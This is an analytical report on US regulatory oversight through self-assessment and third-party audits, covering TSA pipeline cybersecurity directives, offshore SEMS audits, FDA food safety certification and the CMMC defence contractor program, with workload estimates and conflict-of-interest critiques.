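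TSA set out to fix the rules' lack of flexibility. Judging by some of the later wording, uniform login rules were probably hard to apply to the computers that control pumps and valves. Operators may now replace multi-factor authentication (a login that needs more than a password) with other controls that reduce the risk as much. If they can't reset the passwords of some components on schedule, they may document other protections.

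### What TSA approves and what operators test

TSA's *SD Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024), the July 2024 version of the directive, requires each operator to begin by listing its critical computer systems. TSA can dispute the list and add systems to it. An operator that claims to have none must notify TSA in writing, and TSA can demand its reasoning. These rules are a clear improvement on the voluntary program, in which a company could avoid site reviews by reporting that it had no critical facilities.

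TSA then approves two documents. The cybersecurity implementation plan describes the operator's protective measures and when they will be in place. Once TSA approves the plan, the operator must carry it out, and TSA inspects the operator for compliance with it. TSA can require the operator to provide records and access for these inspections.

Each year, the operator submits its cybersecurity assessment plan, which explains how it will test whether those measures work. The plan must include penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the system, and a review of the network design, according to the compliance software company AssurX (2024). The operator also sends TSA a yearly report of the results. Separately, it must keep a plan for responding to cyber incidents and, under the 2023 version, test at least two of that plan's objectives each year, according to the cybersecurity company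 Dragos (2023).

The 2023 version required operators to assess at least 30 percent of their measures each year and all of them within three years. Three years at 30 percent comes to only 90 percent, and operators asked for clarification. In 2024 TSA changed the share to one-third.

This arrangement saves TSA a lot of time. Suppose a regulator has 100 operators, and a full test of one operator's measures takes 60 person-days. If the regulator did all the tests itself over three years, it would need 2,000 person-days a year, or ten staff working 200 days each. If it instead spent three person-days a year on each operator's assessment plan and report, it would need 300 person-days a year, or one and a half staff. With one more employee, it could also back-check a tenth of the tests.

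The drawback of this saving is that TSA approves the schedule but the operator produces the results. The operator can do the tests itself or pay a contractor, so the testers have at least as strong a conflict of interest as an auditor whom the company pays. The directive makes both the operator and its contractor liable if the contractor breaks the rules, but this helps only if someone discovers the violation. A measure that stops working soon after its test could also go untested for almost three years. TSA can reduce this risk by rejecting a schedule that leaves the most important systems until last.

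### How approval went

Operators had until October 25, 2022, to submit their implementation plans, according to Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02C* (2022). By July 2024 every designated operator had an approved plan. TSA therefore took at most 21 months to approve them all, and may have finished much earlier.

TSA probably had around a hundred plans to review, since the directive refers to a law on the 100 most critical pipeline operators. That is far fewer than the thousands that delayed the chemical security program. TSA kept the number low by designating only the operators it considered critical, but this leaves most of the country's 3,000 pipeline companies outside the directives.

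The directives were supposed to be temporary. Scott Gorton, a TSA executive, told Industrial Cyber in *TSA directives enhance oil and gas pipeline cybersecurity* that TSA typically issues them for one year and changes them as needed. The one-year term let TSA correct the prescriptive version within a year, but operators had to plan long-term investments around rules that kept expiring.

TSA proposed a permanent rule in November 2024. It nevertheless issued another version of the directive, which took effect on May 3, 2025, according to Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025). In January 2026, TSA published a notice about the information it collects from pipeline companies. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the notice (2026), the directives still required operators to submit their plans for approval.

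## Offshore oil and gas: safety management audits by accredited outside firms

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started one of the largest oil spills in history. That October the Interior Department issued a rule requiring every company that produces oil or gas in federal waters to have a safety and environmental management system (SEMS). The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which the department created in 2011, revised the rule in 2013.

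Each company writes its own safety management system, puts it into practice and shows it to BSEE on request. Unlike TSA, which approves pipeline cybersecurity plans in advance, BSEE does not approve these systems beforehand. This avoids a backlog of plans awaiting approval, but it lets a company start work before any outsider has judged its system. The first guaranteed outside check is an audit, which must start within two years.

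### What a safety management system contains

A safety management system is the set of routines a company uses to find hazards, decide how to control them, check that workers use the controls, and correct whatever fails. The first version of the rule, *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), came from BOEMRE, a short-lived predecessor of BSEE. It required all thirteen elements of a standard from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association. Before the disaster, the government had proposed requiring only four, according to a review of SEMS audits by BSEE (2024).

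The 2013 revision added four more elements. They let any worker stop a job that poses an imminent danger, give one person on each facility the final say over the work, involve employees in developing the system, and give everyone a way to report unsafe conditions. The current text, eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* (2026), therefore has 17 elements. Some concern paperwork, such as keeping records for a set time, while others govern daily work. Before a job starts, for example, the supervisor must go through its steps, hazards and precautions with the crew.

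An equipment inspection shows whether a valve or a crane works on the day of the visit, but not whether the company would notice if the valve failed next month or would assess the risks before replacing it with a different model. In one SEMS audit, the auditors found lifting slings with unreadable tags, so nobody could tell how old they were or when anyone had last tested them. The company removed the slings from the platform, which would satisfy an equipment inspector, but BSEE classed the removal as a fix of the symptom. An auditor of the management system also needs to know why the company's own checks had missed the slings and whether its other platforms have more of them.

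A safety management system works only if people offshore follow it when they are busy and nobody is watching. That is harder for an auditor to check than procedures and training records, which are easy to read in an office. BSEE says that it and the industry are still looking for ways to close the gap between work as planned and work as performed.

### From audit plan to corrective action

A company must use an accredited audit firm. At least 30 days before the audit, the company sends BSEE a plan listing the firm's qualifications and the facilities the auditors will visit, and BSEE can change the list of facilities. The team leader must come from the audit firm and have no affiliation with the company. The other members may be company employees, and the text of the rule doesn't require any outsiders besides the leader.

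The auditors review the system in the company's offices and then visit 15 percent of its facilities, where they interview workers and observe whether they follow the procedures. For platforms without permanent staff, the auditors can combine visits with photographs, documents and interviews with maintenance workers.

Within 60 days of the end of the audit, the company must send BSEE the audit report and a corrective action plan that names the person responsible for fixing each deficiency. The company could soften the report before sending it, but BSEE (2016) interprets the required "findings" as all the information that the auditor records under the audit standard, which should limit omissions. BSEE can object if the corrective plan is too slow or doesn't address the findings. The company sends an update every 90 days until it has completed every action. Its next audit must start within three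 years of the start of the last one.

BSEE can verify the corrections itself and visit facilities at random. If it has safety concerns, it can order an extra audit at the company's expense or conduct one with its own staff. It can also fine a company or begin disqualifying it from operating offshore. The rules are stricter for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. Companies there need an audit every year they drill, and auditors must cover every facility while drilling is under way. BSEE can shut down operations if the corrections are unsatisfactory.

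### Who accredits the auditors

In June 2015, when accredited auditors became compulsory, BSEE approved the Center for Offshore Safety, an industry organization, as an accreditation body. According to Offshore's *SEMS, safety audits loom large after recent government mandates*, it was the first and, at that time, the only such body. Early on, the center had accredited four audit firms and was considering several others.

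An accreditation body must meet the international standard for such bodies and tell BSEE how it assesses firms, monitors them and withdraws accreditation. BSEE can audit the accreditation body. The rule also adopts the center's documents on what auditors must know and how they must conduct audits.

These arrangements leave BSEE with little routine work. It received 50 audit reports, or about 17 a year, in the latest cycle it has reviewed (late 2020 to 2023). If BSEE spends five person-days reviewing each audit, including the audit plan and corrective plan, and two on each of its four quarterly updates, the total is 17 × 13 = 221 person-days a year, or just over one full-time employee. Repeating two of the 17 audits to check them, at 40 person-days each, would add less than half a full-time position.

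The real number is probably larger, because BSEE also investigates incidents and visits facilities. The Offshore Technology Conference's *What are SEMS Audits Telling Us?* includes the chief of BSEE's SEMS Section among its speakers, but BSEE's 2024 review does not give the number of specialists in that section or the number of inspectors who help them.

### Which facilities the auditors visit

The number of companies is small and has fallen, mainly because of mergers. BSEE received 87 audit reports in the first cycle, 60 in the second, 52 in the third and 50 in the fourth. The number of operators has probably not changed much since then, because in 2026 BSEE estimated that about 60 companies might have to report under a separate rule on well operations, according to PolicyRisk's *BSEE Renews Offshore Well Reporting Rules*.

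These companies had 1,622 production structures in January 2023, down from 2,844 at the end of 2012. With a 15 percent sample, a company with 100 platforms must show the auditors 15 of them every three years. Even if the auditors never visited the same platform twice, they would not reach the last ones until the seventh audit, 18 years after the first.

Auditors have concentrated on staffed platforms. After about a decade of audits, they had visited an estimated 63 percent of the staffed structures still in place and 32 percent of the unstaffed ones. In waters deeper than 200 meters, where companies produce most of the oil, they had visited about 84 percent of production facilities. This tiering is sensible, although unstaffed platforms can also leak oil.

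Coverage of drilling rigs is much worse. Of the 48 rigs and similar vessels active in early 2023, auditors had visited 13 in the latest cycle, and 24 had never been part of a SEMS audit. Rigs often work under short contracts and then leave federal waters. Companies may argue that a newly hired rig has too few records to audit, and that auditing one whose contract is about to end is a waste of time. BSEE can change the list of facilities in an audit plan, but it doubts that the current rule lets it require the list to include active rigs.

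This is a serious weakness in a rule adopted after a drilling rig disaster. Auditors also rarely look at well abandonment or the dismantling of old platforms, although both have become more common.

### What the audits have found

The first results were better evidence that companies arranged audits than that their safety management systems worked. Seventy-three companies had completed an audit by the November 15, 2013 deadline, and BSEE cited 12 others for missing it (Oil & Gas Journal, *BSEE cites 12 offshore operators for not meeting SEMS deadline*). Slides published by the California State Lands Commission (2018) give a compliance rate of 96 percent for the first cycle, when auditors visited 447 facilities.

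At that time companies could still use their own employees as auditors. BSEE's *SEMS Program Summary* (2014) describes wide differences in how the auditors worked and what they reported. Some companies believed BSEE might judge their whole system deficient if an audit found a single failure to meet the standard. BSEE concluded that it should not analyze the results statistically.

Later reports were more consistent. In the fourth cycle, five elements accounted for over 60 percent of all deficiencies:

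| Element | What the company must do | Common deficiencies | Audits with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe work practices | Control dangerous jobs and manage contractors | Workers did not follow the rules consistently, for example when working at heights | 60% |
| Management of change | Review changes to equipment, procedures or staff beforehand | Nobody told workers about a change or updated the diagrams | 49% |
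| Mechanical integrity | Inspect, test and maintain critical equipment | Missed inspections and expired calibrations | 48% |
| Hazard analysis | Identify the hazards of each facility and job | Important hazards missing, old recommendations still open | 48% |
| Operating procedures | Write instructions for normal and emergency operation | Outdated, missing or unused instructions | 40% |

BSEE's *Common Operator Deficiencies Discovered by Safety Environmental Management System (SEMS) Audits* (2020), a safety alert to the industry, had already listed such problems from the audits of 41 companies. An ordinary equipment inspection would probably have missed many of them.

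It is less clear whether the systems are improving. BSEE reports an average of 9.4 deficiencies per audit in the second cycle, 9.2 in the third and 7.8 in the fourth. But its fourth-cycle averages for deepwater and shallow-water companies are 9.5 and 11.5. These figures are inconsistent with 7.8, because an overall average has to lie between the averages of the two groups. BSEE also classes 30 percent of all deficiencies as failures to maintain a system, yet gives 9 percent for one group and 8 percent for the other. Its account of the kinds of problems auditors found is therefore more reliable than the trend in their number.

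Even a correct count of deficiencies would be hard to interpret. An audit may find fewer because the company's system is better or because the auditor is less thorough. Auditors can also label a problem an "opportunity for improvement", which does not have to go into the corrective action plan. BSEE thought some of these read like deficiencies, but the audit firms said they took care to distinguish the two.

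BSEE judged the fourth-cycle reports to be generally very good, but found that some auditors repeated similar, very general praise in many of their reports. Many auditors also used checklists that tested whether a company had the required documents more than whether its system reduced risk. BSEE based these judgements on the reports and on talks with the auditors, so they are a fair guide to how clear and complete the reports are, but not to what the auditors missed offshore.

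The corrective plans were weaker than the audits. Depending on the element, between 17 and 34 percent of the planned actions only repaired the visible problem, for example by removing the slings. At most 10 percent set up a way to check that a correction kept working. In three audit reports, auditors noted that the company still had not corrected deficiencies from an earlier audit, despite having had enough time.

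### Injury and pollution rates

Companies send BSEE yearly figures on their safety and environmental performance. BSEE found that performance levelled off between 2010 and 2022 and at times worsened. It took this as support for its view that companies had stopped making progress in managing the risks of daily operations.

The figures are weak evidence on whether SEMS works. Every company came under the rule at about the same time, so there is no comparison group, and performance might have been worse without the rule. The industry also changed, with 43 percent fewer structures and a larger share of production in deep water. Companies report the numbers themselves. Large blowouts are so rare that a decade without one wouldn't prove much, and ordinary injury rates may be a poor measure of a company's blowout risk.

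### Inside or outside auditors

The 2010 rule let a company choose either its own qualified employees or a qualified third party to audit its SEMS. In 2012 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and technology, examined how BSEE should evaluate SEMS. The committee warned that BSEE's approach could help or hinder the growth of a safety culture, and advised BSEE to consider the role of the operating companies carefully.

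Including employees in audits helps because they know the platform, may recognize a shortcut that an outsider would miss, and will still be there when problems need fixing. A company that leaves the audit to outsiders may treat it as an exam to pass, and the fears BSEE recorded in the first cycle suggest that some companies did so even with inside auditors. But employees depend on the company for their careers and may have stopped noticing bad habits they share.

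The 2013 rule removed the choice and required an accredited firm in every case, with an outsider leading the audit. Employees could still be on the team, which kept some of the benefit of inside knowledge. The reports improved after the change, but this doesn't prove that outsiders are better auditors, because by then companies had more experience with their systems and the reports had become more standardized.

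### An accreditation body with industry roots

The Center for Offshore Safety has oil companies as members, and its slides *Continual Improvement of SEMS Auditing* carry the web address of the American Petroleum Institute (API). API wrote the standard for safety and environmental management systems (SEMS). The center wrote the requirements for auditing those systems, and it accredits the audit firms that companies choose from. Critics can reasonably object that the center has little incentive to remove a lenient auditor, since its members may be that auditor's satisfied clients.

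Defenders can point out that BSEE had to approve the center, can audit it and can approve competitors, and that companies can comply with the rule without joining the center. The industry also has people who understand offshore work, and good companies have an interest in catching careless ones because a disaster at one company can lead to tighter rules for all. The center's members have twice analyzed audit results from across the industry, which might have been difficult for a body without their cooperation.

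This is a reasonable defence of using the industry's expertise, but it does not fully answer the objection about incentives. The rule defines an accreditation body as independent, yet its specific clause on conflicts of interest covers only conflicts with the audit firms, not the more obvious conflict with the companies being audited. Accredited firms do not simply approve everyone, since their audits regularly report several deficiencies per company, but they may still play down the most expensive ones. BSEE could test this by using its existing power to audit a few companies itself soon after the accredited firms finish, and comparing the results.

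### The rule and the regulator in 2026

The current SEMS rule still uses the 2004 third edition of API's standard. API published a fourth edition in 2019 that puts more emphasis on managing risk, and BSEE wants to adopt it because it considers the existing requirements too focused on documents. BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) lists a planned proposal, known as SEMS III, to adopt the fourth edition, add cybersecurity and revise the audit requirements. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026), a rule that took effect in August 2026, updated 40 other industry standards and added 23, but changed only the wording of the references in the SEMS rule.

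A future SEMS rule may also be temporary. The 2025 agenda includes a proposal for all new offshore regulations to expire after five years unless the department extends them.

On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging BSEE with the bureau that leases the seabed to oil companies (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The new agency is called the Marine Minerals Administration. The government had separated the two functions in 2011 so that one agency would not both promote and police drilling (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*). Officials told Schuler that the merger would reduce duplication and leave safety protections unchanged, but lawmakers said it could weaken oversight (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

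The Department of the Interior (2026) requested $286.7 million for the merged agency's main account in fiscal 2027. Energy Central's *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* says the budget would cut staff and funding while the agency takes on more oil leasing and a new seabed mining industry. The cuts would not reduce the number of SEMS audits, because the companies pay for them, but they would leave fewer officials to question the audit reports and go offshore to check that companies have made the corrections.

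## Food safety: private audits and a voluntary federal scheme

The FDA oversees nearly 80 percent of the US food supply. In 2023, about 75,000 food facilities in the United States and 125,000 abroad were subject to FDA inspection, according to GAO's *FDA Food Safety Inspections* (January 2025). In July 2024, the FDA had 432 investigators to inspect them.

The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 requires the FDA to inspect high-risk domestic food facilities at least every three years and all others at least every five. A facility may be high-risk because the food it makes has been involved in recalls or because inspectors have found violations there before. There are about 17,000 high-risk facilities and 58,000 others, so the law requires roughly 17,300 inspections a year. From fiscal 2018 through 2023, the FDA averaged 8,353 a year. The pandemic lowered that average, and state inspectors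 may have covered part of the difference. But the FDA also counts attempted inspections, such as when an investigator finds the plant idle or out of business. These made up nearly a third of the domestic inspections it counted towards its targets.

Even so, the FDA missed its domestic targets in every one of those years, though it came close at first. In 2019, about 7 percent of the high-risk facilities due for inspection did not get even an attempted one. By 2021 the share was 49 percent, and for other facilities it was nearly 74 percent. Officials blamed a 35-day government shutdown and then the pandemic. In August 2024 they were still working through the backlog.

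FDA figures imply that 17,300 inspections would take around 670 investigators, not counting foreign inspections. *Food Safety Modernization Act Voluntary Qualified Importer Program User Fee Rate* (Federal Register, 2025), a notice that sets a fee for importers, reports that domestic food and veterinary inspections took an average of 45 hours each in fiscal 2024. After holidays, training, travel and administration, an FDA employee has 1,160 hours a year for such work, enough for about 26 inspections. Those hours equal 145 eight-hour days, well short of the 200 assumed in the workload formula.

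Foreign inspections are much further behind. The 2011 law set a target that rose to 19,200 a year by 2016. The FDA averaged 917 a year, with a high of 1,727 in 2019. At the average rate, it would take 136 years to visit every foreign facility once. GAO estimates that a foreign inspection costs about $38,700, so meeting the target would cost about $743 million a year. FDA officials call the target unrealistic. In 2023 they calculated that 4,695 inspections a year would work best alongside other safety programs, but they did not give Congress the analysis and do not use the figure for planning. Only 20 investigators specialize in foreign work, and a new investigator needs about two years of training.

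The FDA fills part of the domestic gap by paying states and Puerto Rico to inspect food facilities on its behalf. These inspectors are public officials whom the facility neither chooses nor pays, so the arrangement adds staff without the conflict of interest that private auditors have. But it depends on federal money, and FoodNavigator-USA's *GAO and senators slam FDA food inspection shortfalls* (2025) reports that the FDA planned to reduce funding for state and local food safety programs. Four senators feared this would make the FDA fall further short of its inspection targets.

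### Audits that suppliers buy

Large retailers require their suppliers to hire auditing companies, which check each site against a private standard and usually report a score. Roy Costa, a food safety consultant and former government sanitarian, writes in Food Safety News' *Process and Substance in Third-Party Food Safety Audits* that auditors visit many thousands of sites a year, possibly more than government inspectors do. Two outbreaks showed that a high score can be weak evidence that a site's food is safe.

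In 2008 and 2009, *Salmonella* in products from the Peanut Corporation of America killed at least seven people, made many more ill, and led companies to recall some 4,000 different foods. Several months earlier, a private auditor had rated the plant "superior". But the plant was very poorly maintained and had a serious rodent problem, and an attentive visitor should have noticed at least some of this.

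The contamination itself was harder to find. According to Costa, the company knowingly shipped contaminated products, and private auditors are generally not allowed to take their own samples. They rely on the client's test records, so they have little protection against a client willing to hide a bad result.

In 2011, *Listeria* in cantaloupes from Jensen Farms killed 33 people. Shortly before the outbreak came to light, an auditor from a company the farm had hired gave the farm's packing operation a score of 96 percent and a rating of "superior". FDA investigators later found that the condition of the packing line's conveyor had contributed substantially to the outbreak, and they also criticized the floors and wastewater drainage. The FDA considered the auditor's work seriously deficient, but his company replied that he had done his job with great care.

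Both could be partly right, because the standard left out much of what mattered. Neither the standard nor FDA guidance at the time required a sanitizer such as chlorine in wash water that the farm used only once. The standard also treated testing the equipment for *Listeria* as optional. There was no recognized design standard for equipment that packs whole fruit and no published guideline for the building, so the auditor had few criteria for judging the conveyor or the floors.

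A stricter standard would not necessarily have included the right measures. The court in the Jensen case found that the farm should have used chlorine, but Costa says the scientific literature does not show that a chlorine wash removes much *Listeria* once it has attached to the fruit. He thinks only a positive test from the equipment or the building would have alerted the farm. Omitting such tests seems more important than omitting chlorine, since a test can reveal contamination whatever its cause.

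The scoring also made serious problems look small. In one of his examples, a company that fails to show its recirculated wash water is clean loses 10 points out of more than 1,000. On a 1,000-point audit, a packing house could fail four questions of that weight and still score 96 percent. Very few questions cause automatic failure.

Other weaknesses are in the contract. It can let the supplier limit what the auditor looks at, or cancel the audit halfway through. The supplier usually knows the date in advance, sometimes by months, and can clean up. An auditor who finds contaminated food cannot stop production, and a confidentiality clause may prevent him from telling the authorities. The retailer can cancel its orders, but the report may take several days to arrive, and retailers that need the product often overlook a poor score.

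### The federal certification program

The 2011 law also required the FDA to set up its own system of private audits, which foreign food facilities can choose to join. The system uses the usual accreditation chain, in which the auditors are called certification bodies. A certification body may be a company, a foreign government agency, a growers' cooperative or an individual.

The rule, eCFR's *Accreditation of Third-Party Certification Bodies To Conduct Food Safety Audits* (2015), corrects several faults of the private system. Audits are unannounced. An individual auditor may not return to a facility for a certification audit within 13 months, unless the FDA agrees that the region has too few auditors. An accreditation body must watch a sample of a certification body's audits on site before accrediting it, then observe more within a year and every two years after that. The FDA can check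 the results by auditing certified facilities itself, without the certification body present.

The biggest change is that an auditor who discovers a condition that could cause or contribute to a serious public health risk must immediately tell the certification body, which must notify the FDA, as FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Accredited Third-Party Certification* explains. This duty covers even a consultative audit, which a facility commissions for internal use before it seeks a certificate, so the facility cannot count on keeping serious findings private.

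Participants pay for the FDA's supervision. The fees and staff hours for fiscal 2026 come from a notice in the Federal Register (2025) and from the notice on importers' fees:

| Who pays | Fee | FDA staff time it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation body, first application | $53,440 | 160 hours |
| Accreditation body, renewal | $32,724 | 99 hours |
| Accreditation body, each year | $2,498 | 38 hours over five years |
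| Certification body, each year | $3,122 | 38 hours over four years |
| Importer in the fast-entry program, each year | $9,620 | 39 hours for a new application, 28 for a returning one |

This supervision needs very few staff. The FDA expects to spend an average of 9.5 hours a year on each certification body, so 20 of them would take about a sixth of one employee's time. The hours are low because accreditation bodies do most of the monitoring and the FDA assumes it will visit only 10 percent of certification bodies on site. In about a day a year, the FDA can read a certification body's reports but has hardly any time to repeat its audits.

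FDA's *Accredited Third-Party Certification Program* describes two uses for a certificate. In rare cases, the FDA can require one before it lets a risky food into the country. A certificate also helps the importer that buys from the facility qualify for the Voluntary Qualified Importer Program. Food from importers in that program enters the country faster, and the FDA examines and samples fewer of their shipments. The FDA's laboratory gives priority to the samples it does take, according to FDA's *VQIP Application Portal is Now Open*.

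### Why so few joined

When the FDA proposed the rule, it expected widespread participation and hoped that one trusted audit would replace several redundant ones (Federal Register, *Accreditation of Third-Party Auditors/Certification Bodies to Conduct Food Safety Audits*, 2013). It did not recognize the first accreditation body until January 2018, seven years after the law. The first certification body, Perry Johnson Registrars Food Safety, was accredited that August (Food Safety Magazine, *First Certification Body Accredited Under FDA's Third-Party Program*), and two more had joined by March 2019 (FDA, 2019). The FDA can also accredit certification bodies directly, but had not done so as of July 2025.

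Few importers have used the fast-entry program. An early report, Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Voluntary Qualified Importer Program Update*, counted three. The FDA expected up to seven returning applicants and up to two new ones for fiscal 2026. There could be more certificates than importers, since one importer can buy from many certified facilities, but even nine importers cannot save the FDA much work when it has 125,000 foreign facilities to inspect. The program is still running, and in July 2026 the FDA announced new fees for the following year (FDA (2026)).

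One likely reason is that most food companies can meet their legal duties without the program, which covers only foreign facilities. Other rules under the 2011 law require companies to control hazards and verify foreign suppliers, but Food Safety Magazine notes that those rules refer to "qualified auditors", not the program's accredited auditors. A supplier that already buys a private audit for a supermarket may see little reason to buy another under the federal program.

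The FDA has made private audits easier to rely on by reviewing four of the standards they use and finding that they align with its own rules. But Food Safety Magazine reports that the agency reviewed only the text of the standards, not the quality of the audits or the qualifications of the auditors. Audit quality was a large part of the dispute in both outbreaks.

The costs and benefits also fall on different companies. The foreign facility must undergo the audit, while the importer gets its goods through the border faster. The importer could share that gain by paying more or promising larger orders, but it must first persuade its suppliers to get certified.

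The duty to report probably discourages facilities as well. Suppose certification saves an exporter and its importer $30,000 a year in delays and costs them $20,000 in audits and fees, for a net gain of $10,000. If the auditor has a 2 percent chance each year of finding something that must be reported, and a report would cost them $1 million in blocked shipments and lost customers, their expected loss is $20,000 a year. They are then better off not seeking certification.

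If they stay out, the FDA is unlikely to find the problem. A facility's average chance of an FDA visit is about 0.7 percent a year, though the FDA visits riskier facilities more often. Facilities that are confident in their hygiene have less to fear from an auditor's report, so the program will tend to attract the facilities that least need checking.

The low uptake may have causes other than the duty to report. Facilities that stay out of the program also avoid unannounced visits and fees, and the small reward alone might have kept them away. Removing the duty could bring in more facilities, but it would again let a private auditor find a serious danger without the government learning of it. This trade-off exists mainly because the program is voluntary. If every exporter of a risky food needed a certificate, none could avoid the duty by declining the audit, although some might look for a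 lenient auditor.

### What a high score is worth

Defenders of private audits can point to their reach, since a retailer can demand an audit of every supplier, while the FDA visits very few foreign facilities. Many of the standards come from an open process that includes buyers, sellers, scientists and government. Costa is sharply critical of how audits work but still believes that following the standards reduces the risk of illness.

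His main criticism is that audits serve to protect the buyer from liability more than to protect the public. This explains why auditors may check documents closely but have no power to take a sample or stop a production line. Audits can still be useful, since a supplier that expects one may clean its drains and keep better records. But a buyer would be wrong to treat a high score as proof of safety.

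The two outbreaks are good evidence that a dangerous plant can get a top score, but they cannot show how often this happens. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 plants are dangerous, and that auditors give a "superior" rating to half of these and to 90 percent of the safe ones. Then 10 of the 892 plants rated superior are dangerous (1.1 percent), compared with 10 of the other 108 (9.3 percent). The rating would be quite informative even though half of the dangerous plants received it.

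Two disasters don't show whether real audits are that good, or whether they predict contamination at all. The FDA's earlier shrimp pilot doesn't show this either, because it tested whether auditors followed the method, not whether high-scoring plants produced cleaner shrimp. The federal program began without an estimate of its benefits. The Mercatus Center's *Accreditation of Third-Party Auditors/Certification Bodies to Conduct Food Safety Audits*, a critique of the proposed rule, objected that the FDA had not calculated how many illnesses the rule would prevent, so nobody could work out the cost of preventing each one.

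A proper test would compare audit scores with later laboratory results at many plants, most of which never caused an outbreak. Auditing companies and retailers already have many of the scores, but their confidentiality agreements make the comparison hard for outsiders.

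## Defence contractors: certifying tens of thousands of firms with few assessors

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration has rebranded the War Department, relies on about 200,000 private companies. Many of them keep sensitive government information on their own computers, and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the department's program for verifying that they protect it. Unlike the FDA's certification program, which is voluntary for food exporters, CMMC was going to require an outside audit for many defence contracts. The department suspended that requirement in July 2026, four months before it was due to start.

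### Companies that vouched for themselves

The program grew out of the failure of self-attestation, in which a company declares that it complies and the government accepts this without checking. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that since 2016 the department has applied 110 security requirements to contractors that hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. The requirements come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency. In 2019 the department's inspector general audited contractors' networks and found that companies did not consistently meet the requirements. Congress told the department to develop a common framework, and the department introduced CMMC in 2020.

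False declarations can go uncorrected for years. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced that the aerospace contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace would pay $13 million to settle a case under the False Claims Act, which penalizes false claims for government money. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that the companies had claimed payment between January 2018 and October 2024 while knowing that they did not meet security requirements. They allegedly had no security plans for much of that time and submitted inaccurate self-assessments. The government did not identify any particular break-in. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*, a security vendor's blog post, lists two earlier settlements, of $4.6 million with MORSE Corp and $875,000 with Georgia Tech Research Corporation.

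A few settlements can't show how common false claims are. According to ExecutiveGov, an October 2025 report by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, found that 69 percent of contractors claimed compliance based on self-assessments, but only 1 percent were fully prepared for the new certification rule. CyberSheath benefits from alarming numbers, and a contractor can be secure without having all the paperwork an outside assessment requires. But the gap is so wide that many of the self-assessments were probably too generous.

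### Who assesses whom

For most companies, CMMC adds no security requirements. It changes who confirms that they meet the existing ones. The department sets a level for each contract, depending on how sensitive the information is:

| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company | Every year |
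| 2, self-assessed | Controlled information that is not defence-related | 110 | The company | Every three years |
| 2, certified | Defence-related controlled information | 110 | An outside assessment firm | Every three years |
| 3 | Controlled information tied to critical programs | 134 | A government team | Every three years |

A company that passes at Level 2 or 3 must affirm each year that it still complies. An outsider assesses it only once every three years, so between assessments the department again relies on self-attestation.

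The assessment firms, officially called C3PAOs, are third-party auditors paid by the contractors they assess. The accreditation body is a nonprofit, the Cyber AB, whose contract costs the department nothing. It authorizes assessment firms, publishes the assessment method, hears appeals and runs a website where contractors can look for an assessor. Before the Cyber AB can authorize a firm, the government team that does Level 3 assessments must check the firm's own network against the 110 requirements. A subsidiary of the Cyber AB used to train and certify the individual assessors, but in December 2025 the Cyber AB announced that it was handing this job to ISACA, a professional association.

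Certified professionals can sell companies advice on preparing for assessments. They can also join an assessment team if a certified assessor supervises them and makes all the final decisions. Someone who did both for the same company would be checking their own work, so the Code of Professional Conduct, which the Cyber AB publishes and enforces, has to keep these roles apart.

The inspector general has also examined how assessment firms get authorized. Mondaq's *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks* describes ten recommendations. One was a quality check that a firm has met all 12 requirements before it begins work. Others were to verify assessors' credentials and to create a reauthorization process, so that checks would continue after a firm was approved.

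These steps would keep out unqualified assessment firms, but they would not reveal whether a qualified one is too lenient with its clients. The check of an assessment firm's own network shows only that the firm can protect the data its clients hand over. To find lenient assessors, the department would need its own staff to recheck their assessments.

### A queue that renews itself

About 80,000 contractors need a Level 2 certificate, according to *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (Smith, 2026). In December 2025 there were 92 authorized assessment firms and 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 were qualified to lead an assessment. Another 28 firms were waiting for a government check or for authorization.

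Host (2026) reports in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* that the number of assessment firms had reached 103 by May 2026. An industry executive told Host that roughly 1 percent of the 100,000 companies that needed a certificate had one, which would be about 1,000 companies. This is only one person's estimate.

This leaves about 79,000 companies. A low assumption is that each of the 103 firms completes two assessments a month, and a high one is that each of the 290 lead assessors does.

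| Assumption | Assessments per month | Time to clear the queue | Companies that can hold a valid certificate at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: two per assessment firm | 206 | 32 years | 9% |
| High: two per lead assessor | 580 | 11 years | 26% |
| Pace needed for all 80,000 | 2,222 | 3 years | 100% |

These times are too short because they ignore renewals. Certificates last three years, so at 580 a month, assessors would issue about 20,900 before the first ones expired. After that, renewals would take up all their time. The chemical security office's queue was inside the regulator, and the office could mostly work through it once, but CMMC assessments keep recurring. If each lead assessor did two assessments a month, the program would permanently need about 1,100 of them, nearly four times as many as it had.

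The pace so far has been much slower than the low assumption. If assessors issued 1,000 certificates between December 2024, when the program's rule took effect, and May 2026, they averaged about 60 a month. But most companies did not need a certificate yet, so this rate is a better measure of demand than of capacity.

### Phasing in the requirement

The department's first design drew complaints about its complexity and cost, so in November 2021 it announced a simpler version that would be phased in to give companies time to prepare. An October 2024 rule established the program, and a September 2025 rule put it into defence contracts, starting a 36-month rollout on November 10, 2025.

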